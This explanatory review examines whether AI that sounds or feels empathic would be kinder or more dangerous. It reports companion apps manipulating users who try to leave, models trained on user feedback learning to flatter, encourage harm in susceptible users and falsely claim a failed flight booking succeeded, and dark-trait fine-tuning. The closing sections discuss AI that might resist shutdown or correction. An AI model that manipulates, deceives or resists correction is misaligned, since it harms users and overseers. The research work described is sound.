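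In the experiments with human listeners, the AI also could not choose whom it talked to. A fraudster can, and some of Richard Dorpe's success probably came from finding a lonely widow. Suppose one person in a hundred would fall for his story, and he has time to write to a hundred people. If he picks them at random, he can expect one victim. If he can use their profiles to pick lonely people, and one in ten of those would fall for it, he can expect ten victims without becoming any more persuasive. An AI that can write to everyone at once has less need to choose, unless each failed attempt makes it more likely that someone will report it.

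## How AI that sounds caring can exploit trust and attachment

Richard Dorpe courted E.F. before he asked her for money. Experiments on single conversations miss this slower method, in which someone earns trust by seeming to care and exploits it later. An AI can also seem to care, and whether it feels anything makes little difference at first, because people can only respond to what it writes or says.

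### From a caring reply to a hold over someone

*Processed Empathy* (O'Driscoll and Dechant, 2026) describes how a lonely person might come to depend on an AI companion, a chatbot that acts as a friend or partner. When the person mentions a bad day, the chatbot replies with sympathy and brings up something they said last week. They feel understood, so they come back and reveal more. In time they may decide that the chatbot understands them better than people do, and rely on it for comfort and advice. The company that runs it then has some power over them, because it can change or withdraw the chatbot.

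This is a position paper with no data of its own, but other researchers have tested parts of the sequence.

There is good evidence that AI can sound caring. *Human attribution of empathic behaviour to AI systems* (Festor, Snels and Kleinberg, 2026) used 100 short pieces of advice to a friend facing a break-up, half written by GPT-4 and half by people. In two experiments, with 641 and 500 participants, readers rated GPT-4 as better than the human writers at detecting the friend's feelings (4.1 against 3.6 on a five-point scale in the first experiment). They also rated it as more motivated to engage with the friend (4.2 against 3.9), which is close to empathic concern. They saw no clear difference in affective empathy.

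Telling readers that an AI had written the advice made little difference in the first experiment. In the second, which repeated the label on every page, the AI label lowered readers' ratings of quality and affective empathy. GPT-4's advice still scored higher for quality than human advice, whatever the label.

These readers were judging advice to someone else, but Festor and colleagues also describe studies in which participants wrote about their own troubles. In a 2024 study by Yin and colleagues, replies from Microsoft's Bing Chat made people feel more heard than human replies did, as long as they thought a human had written them. In a 2025 study by Rubin and colleagues, people saw less empathy in a reply when they believed it came from an AI, and were willing to wait much longer for a human one. Knowing that a reply comes from an AI may therefore matter more to people seeking sympathy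 for themselves.

In *Anthropomorphism and Trust in Human-Large Language Model Interactions* (Kadambi, D'Elia and colleagues, 2026), 115 people, mostly young adults, chatted with Gemini 2.0 about biology, history, healthy living or relationships. The researchers varied how warm and competent the model sounded for about half of them, and how much cognitive and affective empathy it expressed for the rest. The table shows how ratings on a seven-point scale changed from the lowest to the highest level of each quality.

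| Quality | Change in trust | Change in how human the AI seemed |
|---|---|---|
| Competence | +2.3 | No clear change |
| Warmth | +0.6 | +1.3 |
| Cognitive empathy | +0.5 | +0.4 |
| Affective empathy | No clear change | +0.5 |

Participants trusted the AI somewhat more when it showed that it understood them. When it sounded as though it shared their feelings, it seemed more human but no more trustworthy. Competence mattered far more for trust than any kind of caring. Moderate warmth or empathy worked about as well as the maximum. But participants only rated their trust and did not have to stake money on it.

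People may confide in an AI for reasons that have little to do with how caring it sounds. *In praise of empathic AI* (Inzlicht, Cameron and colleagues, 2024) cites research showing that people often reveal more to a virtual agent than to a person because they worry less about being judged. *The AI Genie Phenomenon and Three Types of AI Chatbot Addiction* (2026) suggests that a chatbot's memory of past conversations strengthens the user's sense of being understood and encourages further use.

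The last step, from attachment to power over the user, has the least evidence. *Responsible Personalisation* (2026), a review of research on robots, classifies as manipulation emotional attachment that makes users more compliant. When the companion app Replika removed its erotic role-play feature, some users reacted with something like grief, which shows that a company can hurt attached users by changing its product. None of these studies followed the same people from a first caring reply to being exploited, so they don't show how often one leads to the other.

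### Companion apps that resist goodbyes

The best-documented exploitation by companion apps occurs when a user tries to leave. In *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (2025), De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp tested six apps. They had GPT-4o play a user who exchanged four messages with a companion and then said goodbye, repeated this 200 times on each app, and read the replies.

On five of the apps, 374 of the 1,000 replies were manipulative. The share was 59% on PolyBuzz, 57% on Talkie, 31% on Replika, 26.5% on Character.ai and 13.5% on Chai. Some replies complained that the user was leaving too soon. Others said the companion needed the user, or hinted that the user would miss something by leaving. The sixth app, a wellness companion called Flourish, produced no manipulative replies.

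To find out whether these replies work, the researchers had 1,161 adults chat with a GPT-4 companion for 15 minutes and then say goodbye. The companion gave one of six replies, chosen at random, and participants could leave or stay for up to ten more minutes. In a separate experiment, 1,137 people read one of these exchanges and said how likely they would be to stop using such an app.

| Reply to the goodbye | Seconds spent afterwards | Messages sent afterwards | Intention to quit the app (out of 100) |
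|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral farewell | 16 | 0.2 | 46 |
| Says it has one more thing to say | 98 | 3.6 | 43 |
| Pretends to grab the user's arm | 63 | 1.6 | 74 |
| Demands an answer | 55 | 1.5 | 60 |
| Complains that the user is leaving already | 43 | 1.0 | 48 |
| Says it exists only for the user and needs them | 42 | 0.9 | 70 |

All five manipulative replies kept people in the conversation longer than the neutral one did. The hint worked by making people curious, and the pushier replies worked partly by making people angry, so that they wrote back to object. Neither enjoyment nor guilt explained any of the effects. The researchers also read 250 conversations in which people replied at least once more. About three-quarters of these people repeated that they were leaving, and 43% answered politely.

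The most effective reply, the hint, did not depend on attachment or empathy. In a further experiment with 1,160 people, it worked equally well after five minutes of conversation and after fifteen. A television series that ends each episode on a cliffhanger keeps its audience in a similar way. Guilt may matter more in longer relationships, which these experiments did not cover.

The harm seems more likely to come from a business motive than from warmth. Flourish offers emotional support without pressing users to stay, and a public benefit corporation runs it, while the other five apps earn money from subscriptions, purchases or advertising. But the audit shows only what the companions wrote, not why. On three of the apps, the researchers talked to popular characters, and users may have written some of those characters to be possessive.

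The needy replies are also hard to explain as a smart business strategy. Saying that the companion needs the user raised people's intention to quit from 46 to 70, while the hint kept them longest without such an increase. A company that had carefully tested its goodbyes would presumably have chosen the hint, yet needy replies made up 21% of the manipulative ones and hints only 16%. A company that does test its goodbyes could make them both more effective and less annoying, which may be bad for users.

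Chen and Hiniker (2026) studied longer relationships in *Breaking Up is Hard to Do*. They interviewed 16 people who had begun a romance with an AI companion between the ages of 18 and 25, and 13 of them also shared parts of their chats. Companions coaxed them to keep talking, claimed to need their care and sometimes started unwanted sexual exchanges. One threatened suicide when the user suggested breaking up. Chen and Hiniker call such designs "relationship-based deceptive patterns", which benefit the product by exploiting people's impulse to look after a relationship. The study shows that these things happen, but a sample of 16 volunteers can't show how common they are. Chen and Hiniker also infer the profit motive from how the companies make money rather than from evidence of what their designers intended.

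### When people feel for the machine

An AI companion that begs its user to stay exploits the user's empathy without needing any of its own. Fritz Breithaupt and Allen warn about this in *Why We Should Fear Emotionally Manipulative Robots*, published by Zócalo Public Square. They argue that what matters in the near future is which emotions machines can produce in people, and that the question of whether machines will learn genuine empathy is a distraction.

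Suppose a customer at a garage is arguing with a robot about a bill, and you are next in line. The robot asks you to support it and says its makers programmed it not to lie. Breithaupt's account of bystanders suggests that if you take its side, you will soon find the customer unreasonable. He may back down because it is two against one. If the repair was unnecessary, you will have helped the garage owner cheat him.

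Allen and Breithaupt cite an experiment in which children played a game with a robot until an adult ordered it into a closet. The robot protested, and the children sided with it. They also mention a Harvard study in which students let a robot into secured residential buildings because it asked. The first study supports their argument better because it involved a conflict. The Harvard students may just have been helpful, as they might have been to a person carrying boxes.

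Allen and Breithaupt are right that a machine can exploit sympathy without having feelings. But we can't predict from the emotions it produces alone whether it will do harm, since a robot nurse could use a patient's sympathy to get him to take his medicine. The harm also depends on what the machine's developers have trained it to do and who profits, and Allen and Breithaupt themselves worry about commercial interests.

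### Models that learn to sound warm

An AI can also mislead people when nobody is trying to exploit them. In *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026) had GPT-4o rewrite 3,667 chatbot replies in a warmer style without changing the facts. They trained five models from 2024 on the rewritten replies: GPT-4o, two versions of Llama, one of Qwen and one of Mistral.

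Before and after this training, the models answered questions about medicine, trivia, common misconceptions and conspiracy theories. The warm versions gave wrong answers more often, by 7.4 percentage points on average. The gap was 11.9 points when the user mentioned feeling sad and 11 points when the user stated a false belief. In an example from the Oxford Internet Institute's summary of the study (2026), most models will explain that coughing does not stop a heart attack, but a warm one might treat the claim as an interesting idea.

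The harm here comes from training the models to be warm, or at least from this way of doing it. When the researchers trained three of the models on the same conversations in a cold, direct style, their accuracy stayed about the same or improved. All but the smallest of the warm models did about as well as the originals on standard tests of knowledge and mathematics, so the training had not simply made them less capable. Instructing a model to be warm, rather than training it, had a similar but weaker and less consistent effect.

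One possible cause is that people often soften the truth when they are being kind. A model trained on kind-sounding text may learn to avoid contradicting people as it learns the friendly phrases. Empathic concern should have the opposite effect, since someone who wants a frightened person with chest pain to survive will tell him to call an ambulance. Ibrahim and colleagues suggest training on examples of warm but honest disagreement, such as replies by skilled therapists, though they don't know whether this would work.

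Warmth made Gemini 2.0 seem more trustworthy in Kadambi's experiment and made other models less accurate in this one. If both effects occur in the same product, warmth will make people trust it more while making it less reliable. Sad users, who have the most reason to want a warm reply, may be the worst affected.

### Models trained to please

Scientific American's *AI chatbots are suck-ups, and that may be affecting your relationships* describes a study in which chatbots were 49% more likely than humans to affirm a user's point of view. People who asked a flattering chatbot about a personal conflict became more convinced that they were right and less likely to apologise, but they still preferred it to more candid chatbots. Flattery is therefore a predictable result of training a model to win users' approval.

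*On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) tested whether training a model to please users could lead it to manipulate and deceive them. The researchers used Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model that its developer had already trained to behave safely. It talked to users simulated by other AI models, which gave each reply a thumbs up or thumbs down. The researchers then trained it to produce more of the replies that users liked, and repeated the process several times.

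In one setting, users told an AI therapist that they wanted to do something harmful, such as take drugs. Some of these users gave encouraging replies a thumbs up, and the model learned to encourage them. In another setting, the model tried to book a flight and got an error that the user couldn't see. It learned to say that the booking had succeeded.

Even when only 2% of the AI therapist's users would reward harmful encouragement, the model learned to recognise them from their descriptions, for example as gullible or too dependent on the therapist. It gave these users harmful encouragement and everyone else sensible advice. It still targeted them when the descriptions did not call anyone gullible.

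Some invented numbers show why such a small minority can matter. Suppose sensible advice pleases 70% of ordinary users and 20% of susceptible ones, while encouragement pleases 10% of ordinary users and 90% of susceptible ones. If 2% of users are susceptible, the three possible approaches earn these approval rates:

- Sensible advice for everyone: 0.98 × 70% + 0.02 × 20% = 69.0%
- Encouragement for everyone: 0.98 × 10% + 0.02 × 90% = 11.6%
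- Encouragement for susceptible users only: 0.98 × 70% + 0.02 × 90% = 70.4%

The third approach scores highest by 1.4 points, so training for approval pushes the model towards it. A model that couldn't tell the two groups apart would score best by giving everyone sensible advice. An AI that reads people better can therefore do more harm if its training goal gives no weight to their welfare. A developer who looked only at average satisfaction would see it go up.

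The training goal causes the harm in these experiments, and the false booking shows that warmth is not required. No company profited, but the researchers point out that companies have commercial reasons to train on user feedback, because the feedback is free and training on it may increase use. Ibrahim and colleagues mention that OpenAI reversed an update to GPT-4o's personality because of concerns about sycophancy.

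The problem was also hard to fix. Adding safety examples to the training data did little, even when they made up three-quarters of it. Using another model to filter out harmful conversations worked better in some settings, but in the booking task the model stopped lying and started talking users out of their trips, for example by mentioning bad weather. Standard tests for flattery and toxic language often failed to detect the harmful models, and showed nothing unusual when only 2% of users were susceptible.

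Williams and colleagues found similar behaviour in Gemma-2 models with up to 27 billion parameters, but these are small by the standards of late 2026. The simulated users are a bigger limitation, because a short description makes a susceptible person easy to recognise, while a real user might reveal that susceptibility only gradually, or never. But a companion that remembers months of conversation would have much more information about the user.

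### The case for caring AI

Inzlicht and colleagues argue that expressions of empathy from AI could relieve a lot of suffering, whether or not the AI has feelings. Unlike a person, an AI doesn't get tired, and it can express sympathy as readily to a stranger as to a friend. Paul Bloom is a co-author, despite his criticism of human empathy.

In an informal test using prompts based on classic empathy experiments, ChatGPT consistently expressed sympathy and treated different groups alike. Unlike the students in Batson's experiment who moved Sheri Summers up the waiting list, ChatGPT cited fairness as a reason not to favour the person it had sympathised with. This is encouraging but not surprising, because concern changed what the students wanted to do, whereas a chatbot can express sympathy without changing its decisions.

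People do seem to benefit from caring replies. De Freitas and colleagues, who documented the manipulative goodbyes, also report from earlier research that AI companions reduce loneliness because people feel heard. Even O'Driscoll and Dechant accept early evidence that the short-term relief is comparable to that from talking to a person. Inzlicht and colleagues cite a study in which people felt as good after confiding in a chatbot as after confiding in a human. They also cite one in which health professionals compared answers to medical questions on Reddit and judged ChatGPT's bedside manner better than doctors'.

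The long-term effects are less clear. O'Driscoll and Dechant fear that easy conversations with AI will make human relationships seem like too much trouble. Chen and Hiniker cite a randomised trial in which, for some groups of people, a relationship with an AI companion took time and energy away from relationships with others. O'Driscoll and Dechant also argue that nothing can truly care unless it can die. Even if they are right, a caring reply could still comfort a lonely person.

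Inzlicht and colleagues acknowledge that an AI that sympathises with everything may encourage selfish or harmful behaviour, and that people who feel cared for may put the interests of the AI's makers ahead of their own. They also say it is dishonest and manipulative to offer empathy without telling users it comes from an AI.

It can be hard to tell support from exploitation by reading a conversation. *When Chatbots Accommodate* (Chu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) analysed about 47,000 messages from people's conversations with Replika, Character.AI and GPT-4.1. Replika consistently asked distressed users follow-up questions and responded warmly, as both a good listener and a chatbot designed to keep people talking would do.

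Over four weekly conversations with 110 people, GPT-4.1 asked distressed users fewer and fewer questions. When the distress came from within, it also challenged them less and more often set limits or suggested outside help. Suggesting outside help may be the right response to someone in serious trouble, but a chatbot that asks fewer questions may miss how serious the trouble is. The researchers ran the chatbot themselves with minimal instructions, so a companion app's business model cannot explain the change.

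According to *Responsible Personalisation*, influence is acceptable when it serves the user's own goals, is transparent and leaves the user free to refuse. This test is more useful than judging a reply by its tone. It allows an AI companion to encourage a lonely man to phone his sister, but not to make him feel cruel for logging off to do it.

### The legal limits

As of December 2026, the law mostly targets deception and serious harm rather than emotional pressure. The European Union's AI Act bans AI systems that manipulate or deceive people, or exploit their age, disability or social or economic situation, in ways that distort their behaviour and are likely to cause significant harm. A lonely adult does not clearly belong to any of those groups, and an unwanted extra minute of chat is unlikely to count as significant harm. Other rules concern commercial deception and fraud. Chen and Hiniker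 describe a US Federal Trade Commission order that restricts deceptive advertising by the dating company Match Group, and a British charter under which platforms warn users about possible romance scams. Such a charter might have helped E.F., but it does not cover a companion that tells its user it needs them and never asks for money.

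## Whether AI that felt empathy would be kinder or more dangerous

A companion app can write that it needs its user without needing anything. Some researchers think this lack of feeling is dangerous, and that an AI that shared people's feelings would treat them better. Nobody can yet tell whether a machine feels anything, but we can still ask how a machine with feelings would behave.

### The case for machines with something to lose

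Christov-Moore, Reggente and colleagues (2023) argue in *Preventing antisocial robots* that developers have worked on cognitive empathy and on making AI appear empathetic, but have overlooked feeling. They think this promotes sociopathic behaviour, and that preventing it requires "artificially vulnerable, fully empathic AI".

The comparison is with people who learn to respond to others' emotions purely intellectually and continue to harm them. In the University of Southern California article *Can we prevent AI from acting like a sociopath?*, Crable adds that AI lacks even the fear for itself that restrains human sociopaths. Antonio Damasio, a neuroscientist and co-author of the 2023 paper, told Crable that an empathic AI must behave "as if harm and benefit to others are occurring to itself".

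Damasio's proposed mechanism is based on homeostasis, the process by which living things keep quantities such as temperature and energy within a safe range. In 2019 Damasio and Kingson Man outlined a machine that would monitor variables representing its own health and act to keep them in balance. Events could then be good or bad for the machine. If harm to a person upset the same variables, the machine would have its own reason to prevent that harm.

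Feeling empathy could help an AI act well in situations its rules don't cover. Crable imagines an AI that schedules surgery and starts putting the best-insured patients ahead of the sickest. An AI that shared the sickest patients' pain might not need a rule against that.

The comparison with sociopaths is hasty, though, because an AI that reads feelings without sharing them need not have a sociopath's motives. A human sociopath usually wants things for himself, such as money or status, and hurts people to get them. An AI's developers might also train it to improve people's lives without giving it feelings, much as Batson's bystander can want to help an unconscious accident victim who has no feeling to share.

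### Two simulated monkeys

*The Conditions of Physical Embodiment Enable Generalization and Care* (Christov-Moore, Juliani and colleagues, 2025) cites an experiment that tests part of the proposal. In that experiment, described in *Homeostatic Coupling for Prosocial Behavior*, Yoshida and Man (2025) simulated two agents, loosely based on capuchin monkeys that share food through a mesh. One agent has food that the other can't reach, and it can eat the food or pass it to the other agent. Each agent is either well fed or hungry, and a well-fed agent that goes without food has a 10% chance of becoming hungry at each step.

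This agent learns by trial and error to reduce a number called its *drive*, which is about 0.05 when it is well fed and 3 when it is hungry. In some versions the partner's drive counts too:

total drive = own drive + *w* × partner's drive

The researchers set *w* to 0.5, and it plays the same role as the *w* in the model of skill and motive. If only the partner is hungry, passing the food lowers the partner's part of the total by about 1.5. It also creates a 10% risk that the agent itself will go hungry, which adds about 0.3 to the total on average. An agent that looks one step ahead should therefore share at any *w* above 0.1. If both are hungry, an agent with a *w* of 0.5 should feed itself first.

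Agents that could see their partner's hunger but had no stake in it rarely shared food. Agents with a stake kept themselves and their partner fed, and those that could also see the hunger passed food more often when the partner needed it.

In a harder version, the agent had to carry food across a grid and infer its partner's hunger from an "expression", a list of five numbers. Both agents expressed hunger in the same way, so the agent could learn what its own expressions meant and use that to read its partner's. The table shows the average number of steps both survived. Where the researchers tested two ways of presenting the partner's state, it gives both results.

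| Agent with the food | Had learned to read expressions | Had not learned |
|---|---|---|
| Observes the partner, no stake | 356 and 342 | 368 and 295 |
| Observes the partner and has a stake | 2,625 and 2,812 | 1,125 and 1,182 |

Learning to read the partner more than doubled survival when the agent had a stake in the partner's welfare, and made little difference otherwise. Studies of people have struggled to isolate this interaction between skill and motive.

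Yoshida and Man call the stake "affective empathy", but it is a weight they chose, and it is closer to caring about the partner than to sharing a feeling. With a weight of −0.5, the partner's hunger would have lowered the agent's total drive, so the agent would have had a reason to let its partner starve. Sharing the same food supply would have become a disadvantage.

In their 2025 paper, Christov-Moore, Juliani and colleagues suggest that care might also grow out of vulnerability itself. An agent that can die needs to keep its options open, and other agents can help it do so. Over a long life, it may therefore benefit from protecting them, and it may come to treat reliable partners as part of itself. It may also learn that some damage can't be undone and become wary of drastic acts.

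The simulations give little support to the idea that self-interest is enough. Agents that looked after only themselves did not learn to help, even in a version where either one could collapse and need its partner to bring food. Care that depends on usefulness is also a poor fit for eldercare, the first application the 2025 paper mentions, because the people who most need a robot's care, such as a bedridden man, may be unable to do anything for it in return.

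### Training a model to treat others as itself

In *Towards Safe and Honest AI Agents with Neural Self-Other Overlap*, Carauleanu, Vaiana and colleagues (2024) tried a method that does not require a machine to have needs. They drew on findings that the brains of people who perform extreme acts of altruism respond unusually similarly to their own distress and to other people's, while people with psychopathic traits show less similarity. They wanted a language model to represent itself and others more similarly, hoping it would deceive others less.

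The researchers told three models a story that placed them in a house with a burglar called Bob. One room holds a cheap item and another an expensive one. In the story, the model's goal is to steal the expensive item. Bob wants it too and asks which room it is in. Recommending the room with the cheap item counts as deception.

For the training, they wrote pairs of prompts that differed only in whom they were about. In one, the model plans a theft and has to suggest a room to itself. In the other, Bob plans the theft and the model has to suggest a room to Bob. The researchers compared the lists of numbers that the two prompts produced at one of the model's layers and calculated

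loss = average of (number for self − number for Bob)²

If the lists were (2, 5) and (4, 1), for example, the loss would be (4 + 16) / 2 = 10. They then adjusted the model to reduce the loss, but never rewarded it for an honest answer.

The table gives the percentage of deceptive answers. In the last column, the model competes with Bob in a treasure hunt, a story the researchers did not use in training. Before training, all three models deceived Bob in the treasure hunt almost every time.

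| Model | Before training | Asked to be honest | After training | Treasure hunt, after training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 73.6 | 73.2 | 17.3 | 99.7 |
| Gemma 2 27B | 100 | 100 | 9.4 | 0 |
| CalmeRys 78B | 100 | 100 | 2.7 | 0 |

When Bob and the model had seen an object in different places, Mistral and Gemma always correctly identified where Bob thought it was, and CalmeRys did so 95% of the time, so the models had not simply confused themselves with Bob. Scores on a general test of ability hardly changed for Mistral and fell slightly for the other two.

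In a second experiment, a simple simulated agent earned rewards for luring another towards a false target. After overlap training, it moved much like an honest agent, even though deception was still rewarded. Before that training, the researchers could also tell deceptive agents from honest ones by measuring their self-other overlap, with almost no errors once they had enough data. This may help detect deception if it works in more complicated systems.

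These are large effects for so little training. But the training prompts closely resembled the main test, since both involved a theft and the choice of a room. Mistral's honesty did not carry over to the treasure hunt at all. All three models are far weaker than the best ones of late 2026. Asking for honesty had no effect here, so models trained directly to give honest answers would be a harder comparison.

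Even complete success would not make an AI kind. A model that answers Bob truthfully has helped a burglar find the valuables, and nobody trained it to consider the homeowner. Treating others as oneself also works only if one treats oneself well and the others want similar things. An AI that did not mind being switched off might therefore see no harm in a person's death.

### How one circuit could produce compassion and spite

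The strongest reason to doubt that feeling makes an agent kind is that people have feelings and are often cruel. Steven Byrnes, who studies the brain at the Astera Institute to learn how to make AI safe, proposes a mechanism for this in *Neuroscience of human social instincts* (2024).

In Byrnes's account, when you notice your colleague Zoe looking miserable, older parts of your brain register that you are thinking about a person. For a fraction of a second, your brain stops attending to your own bodily feelings. Any feeling it represents at that moment must therefore be one you associate with Zoe, so the older parts can treat it as hers. This gives them a signal that someone seems unhappy.

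Your reaction then depends on a setting in your brain that runs from friend to enemy. If your brain classes Zoe as a friend, her unhappiness feels bad and you want to relieve it, but if it classes her as an enemy, her unhappiness feels good. A further signal, for how much is at stake, strengthens or weakens the reaction, so you might respond more to your boss's mood than to your neighbour's. In the model, the friend-or-enemy setting determines the sign of *w* and the stakes affect its size.

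On this account, compassion and spite use the same information about Zoe and much of the same machinery, so an engineer who copied the circuit into an AI would get both. Byrnes admits that the circuit is speculative and "oversimplified at best", and nobody has located the friend-or-enemy setting in the brain. But the same person can weep for a friend and gloat over a rival, and any explanation will have to allow another person's suffering to cause either distress or pleasure.

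### What can go wrong between feeling and helping

If an AI that collected overdue rent for a landlord felt some of the tenants' fear, it would have a sense of how badly each tenant was doing and a reason to be lenient. But if its developers had also trained it to recover as much money as possible, that aim might outweigh its reason to be lenient.

The AI may also feel more for some tenants than for others. It may give an extra month to a woman who writes movingly about her children and send an eviction notice to a man who is in a worse situation but writes only two curt lines. Or it may come to share the landlord's irritation and see the tenants as opponents.

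In *Against Empathy*, Prinz objects to the same bias in people, and finds concern somewhat better but also of limited use. *How the case against empathy overreaches* (2023) replies that critics conclude too much from evidence that people's empathy is partial. This reply is stronger when applied to machines, because a developer might be able to build an AI that feels equally for every tenant. But someone would have to design the AI to be impartial, since feeling alone would not make it so.

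A subtler problem is that an AI that dislikes sharing fear has a reason not to find out about it. Suppose that reading a frightened message costs the AI 3 units of shared distress, and that helping would remove the distress but take 2 units of effort. Its options are:

- Read the message and do nothing: −3
- Read the message and help: −2
- Leave the message unread: 0

The AI scores higher by helping than by reading the message and ignoring it, but it scores highest by not reading the message at all. An AI that cared about the tenant's situation, whether or not it knew about it, would subtract the 3 units whenever it didn't help, so leaving the message unread would score −3. If it knew that such a message was likely, it would read it and help.

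Byrnes's *Social drives 1* (2025) describes the same temptation in people. They are tempted to look away from a suffering friend, or to persuade themselves that the friend is unimportant, is doing fine or deserves to suffer. He finds it more puzzling that people ever pay attention. Part of his answer is that they like to think of themselves as compassionate, because others would admire them for it, and that worry draws their attention back. If he is right, much of the kindness we credit to empathy depends on other motives, which an AI might lack.

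Byrnes points out that someone who sees a big spider and shuts their eyes can stay afraid because they know it is still there. He thinks the brain can extend its reactions from things it sees to things it only believes, so news of a distant friend's illness also hurts. An AI would need something similar to care about tenants it had stopped hearing from.

Sympathy would also make the AI easier to exploit. As Byrnes points out, if you care how I feel, I can influence you by what I feel or pretend to feel. A tenant with plenty of money could plead poverty in a heartbreaking letter. A fraudster like Richard Dorpe could put on a similar act for a bank's AI, and if the AI shared the feelings he was faking, it might release a customer's savings to him out of kindness.

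Researchers disagree about whether an AI with human-like feelings would share other people's feelings by default. *Empathy as a natural consequence of learnt reward models* argues that mammals do so automatically because of how their brains learn. In *Against empathy-by-default*, Byrnes answers that my being happy and your being happy are not very similar situations, and that brains easily learn to feel differently about them. His argument also suggests that the effects of overlap training might not last, because an AI later rewarded for treating itself and others differently might learn to separate them again.

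An AI that really felt people's distress could itself suffer. *Artificial consciousness*, a 2023 review, mentions a proposal to suspend research on conscious machines until 2050 for this reason. Many unhappy people talk to a popular chatbot every day. If the chatbot shared even a little of each person's misery, its makers might have created far more suffering than it relieved, and it would have a strong motive to stop listening.

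### Models trained on dark-trait questionnaires

Byrnes's circuit flips its sign when a friend becomes an enemy. *"Dark Triad" Model Organisms of Misalignment* (Lulla, Collins and colleagues, 2026) shows that a small amount of training can produce something like this flip in a language model's answers. Some of the team belong to the same university research group as Damasio, and they share the worry that an AI with only cognitive empathy may become manipulative.

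The researchers gave 318 people questionnaires on dark traits and empathy. Most also gambled, played a game about taking over resources, judged moral dilemmas and had chances to lie for money. The researchers then used a statistical method that drops weak predictors to find which results were associated with each dark trait.

People high in psychopathy reported sharing others' feelings less and enjoying others' pain more. More Machiavellian people were also readier to endorse harming someone for a greater good. More narcissistic people claimed more cognitive empathy and told more selfish lies, but when the researchers tested this last model on new people, it did slightly worse than guessing the average score for everyone.

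In the paper's network analysis, affective resonance, which covers sharing and caring, had the highest total strength of links to the other measures, at 1.21. Psychopathy followed at 1.07, then affective dissonance, which covers enjoying others' distress, at 1.00. The paper's summary nevertheless describes dissonance as the central deficit connecting the dark traits. The network doesn't support that emphasis, but it has some basis elsewhere, since dissonance was the best single predictor of people's overall dark-trait score.

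If dark traits mainly involve a lack of shared feeling, the proposal to give AI feelings offers a natural remedy. But if they mainly involve pleasure at others' pain, an agent could have plenty of feeling and still be dangerous.

In the second study, Lulla and colleagues trained seven models, including GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Llama 3.3 70B, on statements from older dark-trait questionnaires. Each statement came with the answer an extremely Machiavellian, narcissistic or psychopathic person would give. The Machiavellian set had only 36 statements. The researchers reworded some statements so that half the answers were "strongly agree" and half "strongly disagree", which kept the models from simply learning to agree.

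They then gave the models new questionnaires, dilemmas and chances to lie. Empathy scores run from 1 to 5, and a *low* dissonance score means more pleasure at others' pain.

| Model's training | Cognitive empathy | Affective dissonance | Endorsed unjustified harm | Selfish lies (out of 3) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (baseline) | 3.62 | 4.64 | 22% | 1.03 |
| Machiavellian | 3.63 | 2.39 | 54% | 1.43 |
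| Narcissistic | 4.16 | 3.17 | 40% | 1.62 |
| Psychopathic | 3.84 | 2.89 | 50% | 1.53 |

The dark models' self-reported understanding of people was at least as high as before, but their answers now also expressed enjoyment of people's pain. They were more likely to endorse harm that neither its consequences nor ordinary moral rules could justify. Training with the opposite answers lowered the models' dark-trait scores.

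These results measure how the models answered questions, not whether they felt anything. Nobody tested whether the models could recognise emotions as well as their answers suggested, and the narcissistic ones may only have learned to overstate their abilities. Training on extreme answers may also have raised their scores for cognitive empathy, since "strongly agree" scores higher than "agree". A tendency towards extreme answers explains the fall in dissonance scores less easily, because the untrained models were already close to the kind end of that scale.

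The results also varied a lot between models and runs. The Machiavellian models' dissonance scores had a standard deviation of 1.33, so some must have changed much more than others. The training was not very precise, since every dark model scored highest on Machiavellianism, whichever trait the researchers had aimed for. It also made the models worse at following instructions, so they don't realistically represent a capable manipulator.

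The study is worrying because it took so little training. Lulla and colleagues think models already contain dark personas, learned from human writing, and that narrow training brings them out. They cite 2025 work by Chen and others on "persona vectors", patterns of activity inside a model that correspond to personality traits, some of which seem to trigger deception or toxic language. If an AI's concern for people depended on a pattern like this, someone with access to the model might be able to reverse that concern in an afternoon.

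### What a designer would have to fix besides empathy

*Towards Empathetic Planning* (2019) lists three properties an AI should have if it uses empathy to assist someone. It should stay uncertain about what the person values and believes, and keep trying to learn. It should aim to benefit the person by their own standards. It should not be Machiavellian, since empathy can also be used maliciously.

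The first two would matter to a robot that looks after a man with a new hip. His exercises hurt, and a robot that only wanted to stop sharing his pain would let him skip them. It should encourage him to do them if he wants to walk again, but perhaps not if he is ninety and would rather be comfortable. It can't find out which he prefers just by feeling what he feels.

To give the robot the third property, a designer could leave out what Byrnes would call the enemy half of the setting, so that *w* never drops below zero for anyone. The robot could still stop a thief from taking the man's wallet, because protecting one person doesn't require wanting another to suffer. The designer would also have to prevent later training from restoring the enemy half.

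To prevent the robot from looking away, the designer could separate what it believes about the man from what it would like to believe. Yoshida and Man's simulation has a simple version of this. The agent learned to read expressions only by checking its guesses about its own hunger against the known answer, and it got no reward for deciding that its partner was fine. A real robot would also need evidence besides the man's expressions, since some people hide or exaggerate their pain.

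The hardest conflict may be over shutdown. Christov-Moore, Juliani and colleagues concede that an AI with a drive to survive might resist being shut down or corrected. But they argue that a powerful AI with no stake in the world may be more dangerous, and that a vulnerable one may accept correction because it shares our priorities. Shared priorities may not make an AI accept shutdown, though, since people share them too and few would agree to be switched off.

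A designer could try to keep the concern for others and drop the concern for self. In Yoshida and Man's equation, the agent helps because of the partner's drive, so its own drive could in principle be given no weight. Even then, a robot that cared only about the man with the new hip might refuse to shut down if it believed he would fall without it. To prevent this, it would have to accept the decision of whoever is responsible for it, even when it believed the decision would hurt him.
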